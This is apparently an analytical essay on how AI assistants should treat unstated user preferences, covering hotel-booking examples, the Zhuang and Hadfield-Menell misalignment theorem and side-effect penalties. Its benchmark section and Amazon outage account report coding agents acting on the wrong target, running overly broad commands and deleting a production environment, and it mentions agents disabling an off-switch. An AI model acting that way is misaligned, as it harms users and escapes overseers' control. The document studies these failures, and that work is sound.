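| The default follows | What the assistant takes silence to mean | What it books here |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest preference | The guest is like most guests | Non-refundable |
| The least expected loss | The guest could be of either kind, with known probabilities | Flexible |
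| The status quo | The guest is content with how things are | Whatever they had last time |
| The conventional expectation | The guest thought it went without saying | Whatever is normal for such bookings |
| The wish to make people speak up | A guest who cared would have objected | Non-refundable, with a clear warning |

Following the most common preference works well when either mistake would be about equally bad. It fails here because it considers how many guests have each preference but not how much they would lose from a wrong choice. Minimizing expected loss accounts for both, but the assistant has to estimate the share of guests with each preference and the size of their losses. Rough estimates are often enough. If the assistant knows only that 20% to 40% of silent guests need flexibility, the flexible rate is the better choice anywhere in that range.

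The status quo is a sensible guide if the guest chose their last rate themselves. If the assistant chose it by default, repeating it copies an old guess, and each new booking makes that guess look more like a preference. When a system changes existing things, such as the files on a computer, the status quo means leaving them alone, and some researchers build this in as a penalty on change.

Convention can protect guests who would never think to mention the lock on the door, but conventions about cancellation differ. A business traveler may assume they can cancel until the day before, while someone on a discount site expects to lose their money if they cancel. The assistant has to know which convention the guest has in mind.

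The idea of a default that makes people say what they want comes from contract law. Courts often fill a gap in a contract with the term that most parties would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes pick a term that at least one side doesn't want, to give that side a reason to reveal what it does want. They called this a penalty default. Under American sales law, for example, a court can supply a reasonable price if the contract leaves it out, but it generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity, so the parties have to write the quantity down.

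An assistant could do the same by writing, "I'll book the non-refundable rate tonight unless you tell me your plans might change." Guests who need flexibility stand to lose €60, so they have a good reason to reply. If 90% of them do, the expected loss is €1.80, plus the time everyone spends reading the message. If only 20% reply, the loss is €14.40, and the assistant would have done better to book the flexible rate without asking. The penalty prompts replies from people who see the message, understand what "non-refundable" means and can answer easily, while others who need flexibility pay it.

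### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec combines several of these policies. OpenAI wants its models to assume that a user has preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", and to avoid trivial questions. The company has since revised the document twice. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the main changes concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits.

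For cancellation, "average" can mean two things. The typical guest has no use for flexibility and wants the cheaper rate. But flexibility is worth €72 to each guest who needs it, before subtracting its €12 price, so its average value over all guests is €21.60, well above that price. A model that goes by the typical guest would book the cheaper rate, while one that averages over all guests would book the flexible rate.

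Other passages in the document are closer to a rule of minimizing expected loss. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. They should first look for the answer in the conversation, the user's files or the web, and ask only if they are still unsure. When a model acts as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, it should minimize the expected irreversible losses from a misunderstanding. That points to the flexible rate, because a guest who cancels a non-refundable room loses the money.

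In OpenAI's examples, the choice depends on how likely each meaning is. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another Rochester. But if a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which team they mean, because it could be a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. A wrong guess would do about as much harm in both cases, but only Rochester has one meaning that is clearly the most likely. If the model's memory shows that the user follows the San Francisco team, it should give that roster without asking.

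The document also distinguishes defaults by how easily a user can change them. Context alone can override what OpenAI calls a guideline, whereas other defaults change only with an explicit instruction. An assistant should treat its assumption about cancellation as a guideline. If a guest writes "this meeting keeps moving", the assistant has a good reason to book the flexible rate, even though the guest hasn't mentioned cancellation.

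Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. The lock on the door is clearly one of the unstated standards that Anthropic's constitution calls "background desiderata". A refundable rate is harder to classify, since guests disagree about whether it is worth paying for. A model that treated it as something everyone takes for granted would be making the kind of assumption the constitution warns against, even if booking it turned out to be the better choice.

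OpenAI acknowledges that the models it has released don't yet fully follow its document.

### When agents ask

AM-Bench, the test in which Huang and colleagues made 48 computer tasks vague or incomplete, also recorded when agents asked for clarification. Nobody answered, so the researchers estimated how much an answer would have helped. Whenever an agent asked, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and software on the fully specified task. The table shows the share of runs that finished the task and respected its constraints.

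| What was wrong with the request | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing. An agent that knows which file to read but not what to produce from it can't get far, so it has an obvious reason to ask. When a constraint was missing, agents could still finish the job, and they rarely asked. Cancellation terms are like a missing constraint because either rate gives the guest a room, so an assistant that asks only when it is stuck will never ask about them.

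When the context was unclear, agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens (words or parts of words) than the roughly 107,000 they needed for the full task, but succeeded much less often. Huang and colleagues suggest that some of the extra work went into finding and comparing possible sources of data. Searching is a good alternative to asking only if the answer is somewhere the agent can look, and an agent can't find out from a hotel website whether the guest's meeting might move.

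How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the software framework that ran them. Averaged over the five models, they asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs with NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three frameworks. A developer may be able to make an assistant ask more often without training a new model. The estimates of success are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that one answer supplies everything the request left out.

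Models can also hold back when they already know enough to act, as GPT-6 Astra did in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*.

### Agents that don't notice the gap

Agents that write research reports can produce one even when the query leaves out something the user cares about. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) begins with three junior researchers who used such an agent for two weeks and who reworded and resubmitted their query whenever a report disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained something the first one didn't. In 45% of those 176, the first query lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population. In 37% it lacked a precise term, and in 33% a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

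Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. A language model scored every report by how well it covered what the original question asked for. These are the results on the largest test when all the details were missing:

| Agent | Score with the full query | Score without the details | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
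|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Nobody had told the agents that a query might be incomplete, and saying so in the prompt might raise the share that asked. The shares also varied between tests, and on another test DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of runs. GPT-5.4's lower score may come partly from the runs in which it asked, since the judge has little to score when an agent stops to ask.

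A reader would have trouble spotting the problem, because the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before. One query was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the query didn't mention the operation, the report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Some omissions do no harm. Another query asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. When the researchers removed the severity, the report covered severe cases anyway and kept its perfect score. Leaving out preferences about the answer usually lowered scores only a little.

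When queries were incomplete, more of the agents' search terms came from neither the user nor the documents the agents had already found. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents fell back on what they had learned in training. If so, the agents filled the gaps with whatever training had made most likely, and nobody had chosen those defaults by weighing what the user might lose.

### Which question is worth asking

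Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to decide when another agent should ask a question. After each action the agent takes, such as looking up an order, this "clarifier" either writes a question for the user or stays silent. Its reward for a question is

R = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

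G is a text that describes what the user really wants, and L is its length in tokens. The conversation so far is x, the question is Q and the user's answer is A. The reward is positive if the exchange makes G easier to predict. Asking nothing earns zero, and a question that only adds distracting material can earn a negative reward. During training, a simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, so the clarifier couldn't earn a reward by asking "Anything else?"

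The researchers trained the clarifier on 500 recorded customer-service conversations for a retailer, then tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task, and tasks took only 0.3 more steps. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. In a test with one agent, a clarifier trained on another model's judgments of which questions were good scored 13.2%, compared with 15.4% for no questions and 17.8% for the clarifier trained with the reward above.

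The gains are modest. On the airline tasks, where the clarifier helped most, it improved the average agent's result by 5.4 points, or fewer than three extra tasks out of 50. Missing information was also only part of the difficulty, since the agent in the comparison of training methods succeeded 18% of the time even when it had the user's full wishes from the start.

Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions the agent could ask. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then leveled off or fell at higher limits. They think too many exchanges fill the conversation with material that distracts the agent. If so, asking too many questions can make the result worse even for a user who doesn't mind answering them.

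A question can yield a lot of information but be worth little to the user. The next table shows both the information in the answer about cancellation, in bits, and its value to the user. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Share of guests who need flexibility | Better default | Information in the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
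| 2% | Non-refundable | 0.14 bits | €1.20 |
| One sixth | Either | 0.65 bits | €10.00 |
| 30% | Flexible | 0.88 bits | €8.40 |
| 50% | Flexible | 1.00 bits | €6.00 |
| 90% | Flexible | 0.47 bits | €1.20 |

The question yields the most information when the guest is equally likely to be of either kind, but it is worth the most when the probability is one sixth, where the two defaults are equally bad. Information and value differ more when the assistant compares questions about different attributes. If half of all guests prefer feather pillows and half prefer foam, but a wrong guess costs them 20 cents, asking yields a full bit and is worth 10 cents. An assistant that maximized information would ask about pillows before asking about cancellation. The distinction matters less in tests like the airline one, where a single wrong detail can fail the whole task, but a booking assistant should multiply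 the probability of each possible mistake by its cost.

Neither method helps if the assistant doesn't know that rates can differ in their cancellation terms. One remedy is a checklist for the type of task. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) describes a program that writes such checklists from finished examples. One language model is given an incomplete request, a correct answer and a draft checklist, and writes a fuller request without giving the answer away. A second model tries to carry out the fuller request, and the program revises the checklist according to how well the second model does. For short programming tasks, the resulting checklist includes whether a function may change its input and whether the order of the results matters.

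When a model had such a list in its instructions and could question the user for up to ten turns, its success rose by about 33 percentage points on incomplete programming tasks and about 14 points on incomplete math problems. A hotel company could build a similar list from past bookings that guests complained about or changed. The list would omit anything past guests never raised, but it would probably include cancellation.

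### Stating an assumption and going ahead

Gaps that are each too small to ask about can together justify a message. Suppose a booking leaves ten minor attributes open, such as the floor and the type of bed, and guessing each one has an expected loss of €0.60. If answering a question takes €1 worth of the guest's attention, none of the ten is worth asking about separately, but the guesses together have an expected loss of €6. A single message that lists all ten assumptions might take €1.50 worth of attention. If it lets the guest correct the mistakes that account for half the loss, it saves €3 and is worth sending.

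In OpenAI's example of such a message, an assistant asked to plan and book a business trip to London lists what it intends to do before booking anything. It assumes that the user prefers non-stop flights, gives itself a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish, and asks for corrections, so the user can settle everything in one reply. OpenAI also warns that asking people to confirm every trivial step could teach them to approve requests automatically. A guest with that habit would approve a non-refundable rate without reading it.

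Stating an assumption doesn't by itself make a report better. In three of the four kinds of incomplete query that Wen and colleagues tested, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Stating the assumption probably didn't cause the larger loss. As the researchers suggest, agents may have noticed the gap mainly when the query was very unclear, and any guess is likely to fail on such queries. The study also scored the first report, before a user could respond to it, so it doesn't measure how much users gain from being able to correct an assumption. Its results are still a good reason to ask when a query is very unclear.

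For the cancellation terms, whether to choose a default or ask a question depends on the cost of a question and how many guests respond to a statement. Suppose reading a message costs 50 cents, and half of the guests who have no use for flexibility reply to say so.

| What the assistant does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Books the flexible rate and says nothing | €8.40 |
| Books the flexible rate, says so and offers to switch | €4.20 + €0.50 = €4.70 |
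| Asks and waits, when a question costs the guest €3 | €3.00 |
| Asks and waits, when the guest is on a flight and the delay costs €10 | €10.00 |

Asking is best when the guest is already in the conversation. When they are on a flight, the assistant should book the flexible rate and tell them.

The assistant can offer to switch only because the flexible rate is reversible. If the guest replies that their plans are fixed, the assistant can cancel the room and rebook it at the lower rate, as long as that rate is still available. If it had booked the non-refundable rate and then said so, a guest who needed flexibility would have learned of the mistake only after the €60 was at risk. OpenAI encourages its models to take preliminary steps while asking a question, and to prefer steps they can easily undo. When an assistant can't undo a step, such as paying for a non-refundable room or deleting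 a folder, it has to state its assumption beforehand and leave the user time to object.

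## How optimization changes attributes the objective omits

An assistant that neither asks about an attribute nor chooses a default for it leaves the attribute out of its objective, the rule it uses to rank outcomes. Amodei and colleagues observed that such an objective is in effect indifferent to the attribute. In their example of a robot that moves boxes, the designer could subtract points for breaking a vase, but would also have to think of short-circuiting a socket, damaging a wall and everything else that could go wrong.

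The user may care about an attribute that the objective omits. A developer can see from the objective that the attribute has no weight, but not whether changing it would make an outcome better or worse for the user. The omission is correct if the user is indifferent to the attribute. Otherwise, the harm depends on how the system changes the attribute while optimizing for something else.

### Why omitted attributes can end up at extremes

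The argument that optimization pushes omitted attributes to harmful extremes has three premises:

1. The user cares about the attribute.
2. The attribute competes with something the objective rewards, so giving up some of it frees money, time, space or another shared resource.
3. The system optimizes hard, meaning that it keeps looking for improvements long after it has found the easy ones.

Russell warned that a system will often push unconstrained variables outside its objective to extremes. He compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". AI Impacts, whose wiki collects arguments about AI risk, quotes the warning along with two claims that precede it. The first is that human values are very difficult to pin down, so an objective may not match them. The second is that a sufficiently capable system will try to acquire resources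 because they help with its task. This is a reason to expect competition, since the system would leave fewer resources for everything else.

Suppose an assistant is searching a city where quiet rooms cost more. It scores each room from 0 to 10 for price (x) and for quiet (y), and no room has x² + y² above 100. The guest values both equally, so a room is worth x + y to them, but their request mentions only price. The assistant therefore maximizes x. As it searches, it finds these rooms one after another:

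| Price score | Quiet score | Value to a guest who wants both | Value to a guest who cares only about price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 2.8 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The price score improves at every step. For the guest who wants both, the search helps at first, because the early rooms are much cheaper and only a little noisier. The best room for this guest would score about 7.1 on each attribute. Beyond that point, each improvement in price is worth less to the guest than the quiet lost, and the last step loses 2.8 points of quiet to gain 0.4 points of price. An assistant that stopped after two rooms would have helped this guest, but a more thorough one leaves them worse off than the first room would have.

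### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. It makes five main assumptions:

- The user prefers more of every attribute, other things equal. Noise therefore has to enter the model as quiet.
- Every attribute uses a shared resource, so once the resource runs out, more of one attribute means less of another.
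- Each attribute has a floor, a lowest level it can reach.
- The objective covers only some of the attributes, and it rises whenever one of those rises.
- The system keeps improving the objective until it reaches the highest possible value or, if there is no highest value, keeps increasing it without limit.

Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final outcome, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Suppose quiet is above its floor in the final outcome. The system could then reduce quiet slightly and use the freed resource to improve the price. That would raise the objective, so the outcome can't have been final.

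Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the outcome in this theorem isn't necessarily bad for the user. Suppose scores now measure changes from a starting room, so negative numbers mean "worse than before", and the limit is x + y ≤ 0. If the guest still values a room at x + y, they gain a point on price for every point of quiet they lose. Quiet falls to its minimum, but the guest, who cares about quiet, is exactly as well off as at the start.

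The second theorem identifies when the harm can grow without limit. Let U(s) be the user's utility for outcome s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 describe what is feasible if we ignore the floors. For any utility level u, consider the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states where the user's utility is at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad for the user. Under this condition, for every incomplete objective that fits the model, any omitted attribute, and any u, however low, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that optimization eventually brings the user's utility down to u or below. If the condition fails, a system can pursue some incomplete objective as far as possible while the user's utility keeps returning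 to a fixed level.

A guest with diminishing returns satisfies the condition. Keep the limit x + y ≤ 0, but let the guest's utility be

U = 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ

Each further point of improvement is now worth half as much as the one before, and each further point of deterioration hurts twice as much. The assistant still maximizes the price score alone:

| Floor for quiet | Final price score | Final quiet score | Guest's utility |
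|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −5 | 5 | −5 | −30.0 |
| −10 | 10 | −10 | −1,022.0 |

The harm depends on how noisy the room can get. The guest in Vienna was choosing among rooms between 30 and 70 decibels and would pay €1 to avoid each decibel. Noise can therefore do this guest at most €40 of harm, however hard the assistant searches, and the lower price makes up for some of that. The theorem is more worrying for attributes that can get much worse before they reach a limit.

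Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective contains only the first two. The squares of the four levels cannot total more than 100. As the system optimizes, the designer's utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. If the initial ranking has high diversity and well-being, utility eventually drops below its initial value whichever two attributes the objective contains. If no level can go below zero, maximizing the sum of two attributes gives each of them about 7.1 and leaves the others at 0, for a total of 14.1. Giving all four a level of 5 would total 20. These numbers are invented and don't measure the harm on any real platform.

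The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as how much the user gains from it per unit of the shared resource. In the first hotel table, price has the higher sensitivity until the two scores are equal, and quiet does after that. A guest who noticed the change could tell the assistant to stop, or to look for quiet instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a user can keep gaining by repeatedly updating the objective to cover the most sensitive attributes. This works only if the system moves slowly enough for the user to react and doesn't waste resources. If the system might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for almost no gain, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the system off immediately. The system can also avoid harm by holding omitted attributes constant, an idea behind penalties on change.

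### When an extreme does no harm

The guest in the last column of the hotel table cares only about price. The assistant books the same room for both guests. It has the lowest level of quiet, but for this guest it is the best room in the city. An extreme value of an attribute is therefore evidence of harm only if someone cares about that attribute.

The theorem can't contradict this, because its first assumption rules out indifference. By definition, the model includes only attributes the user cares about. The assumption also excludes the guest who likes six bars best, unless the attribute is defined as closeness to six.

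An omitted attribute doesn't always compete with the objective for a resource, either. In some cities, rooms on the outskirts are both cheaper and quieter. A guest there who wants quiet but forgets to mention it gets a quieter room anyway, because searching for a low price also favors quieter rooms.

If an attribute doesn't affect anything the objective rewards, the system has no reason to push it in a particular direction or to keep it fixed. Suppose a robot vacuum bumps the same chair at every cleaning and moves it 10 centimetres in a random direction. After 100 cleanings, the chair will typically be about a metre from where it started. If the robot gained something by pushing the chair the same way each time, the chair would have moved 10 metres, or as far as the walls allowed.

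Drift is harmless if the owner doesn't care where the chair stands. But if they placed it carefully beside a lamp, most movements will make things worse. Amodei and colleagues expect random changes to be bad more often than good because the environment is already fairly good by people's standards. The extremes argument doesn't apply to the chair, but its owner still has a reason to mention the chair.

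### A tiny weight with the wrong sign

A weight of nearly zero is not as safe as zero if no other term offsets it. Suppose a light sleeper would pay €2 a night for each bar fewer near the hotel, but an assistant has estimated from a few bookings that they would pay one cent for each bar more. It finds two rooms that are identical except that one has no bars nearby and the other has fifteen. The fifteen bars add 15 cents to the second room's score, so the assistant books it, though that room is worth €30 a night less to the guest.

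The assistant would make the same choice if the estimate were €100 per bar or a millionth of a cent, because nothing else in the objective separates the rooms and only the sign of the weight matters. The size of a wrong weight matters only when another consideration favors the other option. If the noisier room cost €1 more, for example, that would outweigh the 15 cents and the assistant would choose the quiet room.

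If the objective omits noise, giving it a weight of exactly zero, the assistant might pick either room, depending on how it breaks ties. A tiny positive weight makes it pick the noisier one every time. Weights estimated from data are rarely exactly zero, so a system that learns its weights can turn a chance pattern into a consistent bias, unless it applies a cutoff like the one Nasiriany and colleagues used for robot goals.

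OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward unintentionally led several of the company's models to use words like "goblin" more often. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. After GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, the company traced much of it to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage that personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

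The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. During training, mentions also rose in samples without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in samples with it. OpenAI thinks that later training on the models' own outputs reinforced the habit. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI's coding tool needed an instruction to limit goblin mentions.

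The case supports part of the argument, since it shows that a reward can push an attribute its designers never thought about, and keep pushing until someone notices. But OpenAI says it had given creature metaphors "particularly high rewards", so their weight may not have been tiny. The models also didn't go as far as writing only about goblins, presumably because such answers would have done badly on everything else that training rewarded.

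### Coding agents that guess

Most current agents are language models that respond to an instruction rather than a formula with some attributes missing. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what such agents do when an instruction doesn't settle how far they may go. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers tasks in maintaining and running software, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based its 69 families of tasks on documented incidents, security flaws or the known behavior of tools.

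Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of certainty about its target, and two levels of possible damage. An unclear version might refer to "the old one" when several objects fit that description. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so any difference in behavior comes from the wording.

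A program compares the system before and after each run and scores two kinds of violation separately. "Wrong target" means the agent acted on an object other than the intended one. "OverScope" means it did more than the task required, for example by using a command that was too broad. A run counts as a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended and committed neither violation.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a language model and the software that runs it. Their abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. This is the share of runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%:

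| Software and model | Wrong target, all runs | Excess scope, all runs | Either, all runs | Either, when the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 68% |

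DeepSeek-v4 crossed a boundary in far more of its runs than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, mainly because it acted in 83% of them, while Haiku acted in about 48%. When they did act, the two models were about equally likely to overstep. Haiku often asked a clarifying question instead of acting, which DeepSeek-v4 almost never did.

The two violations also overlap heavily. The totals imply that 84% to 95% of runs with a wrong target also had excess scope, depending on the agent, so it would be a mistake to add the two columns or treat the violations as independent problems.

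To see what caused the violations, Ji and colleagues looked at the runs in which an agent acted and combined the results for all five agents:

| Instruction | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target named uniquely | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target least certain | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Little possible damage | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared or production system | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

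This pattern looks more like guessing than extreme optimization. When the instruction didn't identify the target, the agents usually inferred a plausible one from the files around them and acted on it. Deleting the wrong branch doesn't help an agent delete the right one, so there was no trade-off between a rewarded attribute and an omitted one. Under the extremes argument, harm should also increase as a system optimizes harder, but the benchmark doesn't vary how hard the agents optimize. Some of the low success on the least certain instructions is unavoidable, since an agent can't reliably pick the intended object when several fit. The agents still acted in 59.5% of the runs with those instructions, which is more informative than their low success rate.

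The agents' near-total disregard for possible damage is harder to interpret. We would expect it from a system that gives damage no weight, so it fits the idea of implicit indifference. But the agents didn't cause more damage in order to do better at the task. They behaved much the same whether a mistake would affect a test folder or a shared production system.

In 8% to 15% of all runs, the agent exceeded the scope without acting on a wrong target. These violations are closer to what the extremes argument describes. A broad command can be the easiest way to finish a job, and an agent that chooses it for that reason gives up the safety of everything nearby, which the instruction didn't mention. The benchmark can't show whether the agents were saving effort, because an agent that misunderstood the command would leave the same traces.

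The type of system also mattered. Excess scope occurred in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control tasks and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks. In the other seven areas, it ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%. Ji and colleagues explain that changing a shared control, such as a routing rule, also affects things beyond the named target. Here omitted attributes change because the system's parts are connected, even when they don't compete for a resource.

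The agents worked in isolated containers, some with simulated services, and nobody had to approve their commands. The rates therefore don't predict how often accidents happen in companies where people review such changes. The models are also smaller or older than the best ones now available. Still, the results suggest an easy remedy, because a user who names the exact object removes the gap that caused most of the errors.

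### An outage at Amazon

Omitted attributes can matter in real operations too. On February 20, 2026, Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage the previous December. Reuters cited a *Financial Times* report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes to a system that customers used, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

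Amazon describes the event as extremely limited. It affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The company attributes the outage to misconfigured access controls, which it says can occur with any developer tool. It now requires a second person to review access to production systems. The Standard reported that a spokesperson called the outage "user error".

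The outage resembles the extremes argument if the task described only the final state of the environment. Deleting everything and starting again would then be a good solution, because the task gave no weight to keeping the service available in the meantime. An engineer would normally assume that the service should stay up. But Kiro may also have misjudged how long the rebuild would take or what else depended on the environment, and a system that gives weight to availability could make either mistake.

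Amazon's explanation doesn't settle which of these happened. The access controls determined which actions Kiro could take, while its instructions and training influenced which one it chose. Tighter controls would have prevented the outage in either case, so they are a sensible precaution even when nobody knows why an agent acted as it did.

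## Penalizing change when preferences are unstated

A designer who fears that a system will push omitted attributes to extremes can penalize it for whatever it changes. A single penalty saves the designer from listing every vase, socket and wall. But it also gives the system a reason to disturb every unmentioned attribute as little as possible. This is the opposite mistake to omitting the attribute, because it treats a user who doesn't care whether the attribute changes as if they did.

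### Six cushions and a vase

Suppose a cleaning robot can take three routes through a living room. Route A takes 10 minutes and moves six cushions that nobody cares about. Route B takes 14 minutes and disturbs nothing. Route C takes 9 minutes and breaks a vase, which the owner would wait an extra 50 minutes to save. The designer charges the robot one minute for each object it disturbs.

| Route | Time | Objects disturbed | Time plus charge | Cost to the owner |
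|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 cushions | 16 | 10 |
| B | 14 | None | 14 | 14 |
| C | 9 | 1 vase | 10 | 59 |

The robot breaks the vase, just as it would have with no penalty. The owner would have chosen route A, but the penalty scores moving six cushions as six times as bad as breaking one vase.

No penalty, however high, makes the robot choose route A, because A is slower than route C and disturbs more objects. If the penalty is below five minutes per object, the robot takes route C. Above five, it takes route B, and the owner waits four extra minutes so that the cushions aren't disturbed.

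The robot needs a different weight for each kind of object, though the weights can be rough. It takes route A if the penalty for moving a cushion equals less than 40 seconds of delay and the penalty for breaking a vase equals more than five minutes. The designer could set these weights the way swing weights are set, by asking how long the owner would wait to keep the vase whole, but the general penalty on change was supposed to make such questions unnecessary.

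*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), which describes a planning framework, assumes that domain experts and ethics specialists set the penalties, for example on a scale from 1 to 3. If they gave a moved cushion 1 point and a broken vase 3, route A would incur 6 points and route C 3. The robot would never take route A, however many minutes each point counted for. To avoid this, the experts would have to know that this owner doesn't mind if cushions are moved.

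### Charging for lost options

Researchers have looked for a charge that separates vases from cushions without asking anyone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s₁; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s₁ is the state the action leads to, and s′ is the baseline state used for comparison. The function d measures how much the two states differ, and β sets the size of the penalty.

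One simple penalty depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Any irreversible action receives the maximum penalty, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, the penalty gives it no further reason to avoid damaging the rest of the kitchen.

Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

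d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. Without discounting, in a predictable environment, R is 1 if the agent can reach x from s and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the vase in the living room is either whole or broken and each cushion has two possible places. Ignoring the robot's own position, there are 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Breaking the vase rules out 64 of them, which adds a penalty of β/2. Moving the cushions rules out none, because the robot can move them back. The totals are now 10 for route A, 14 for B and 9 + β/2 for C, so the robot takes route A whenever β is above 2.

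This is an improvement, but it works here only because the robot can't repair the thing the owner values. The penalty would be the same if the robot crushed a used paper cup instead of breaking the vase. If the owner had spent an hour arranging the cushions for a photograph, there would still be no penalty for moving them. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest learning weights for them from human feedback.

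Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures changes in what the agent could achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and define its reward as

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Breaking a vase changes how well the agent could pursue every goal that involves an intact vase, so the agent is penalized for breaking it even if none of its goals is the owner's.

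The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could disable its own off-switch without penalty, because staying on lets it achieve more. But, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, the formula also penalizes changes that people would welcome.

### What the robot compares the world with

The choice of baseline determines which changes the agent is penalized for. Each of the three main candidates can encourage a particular kind of bad behavior.

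| Baseline | State used for comparison | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | The agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent opens a door, then leaves it open although the wind will knock over a vase |

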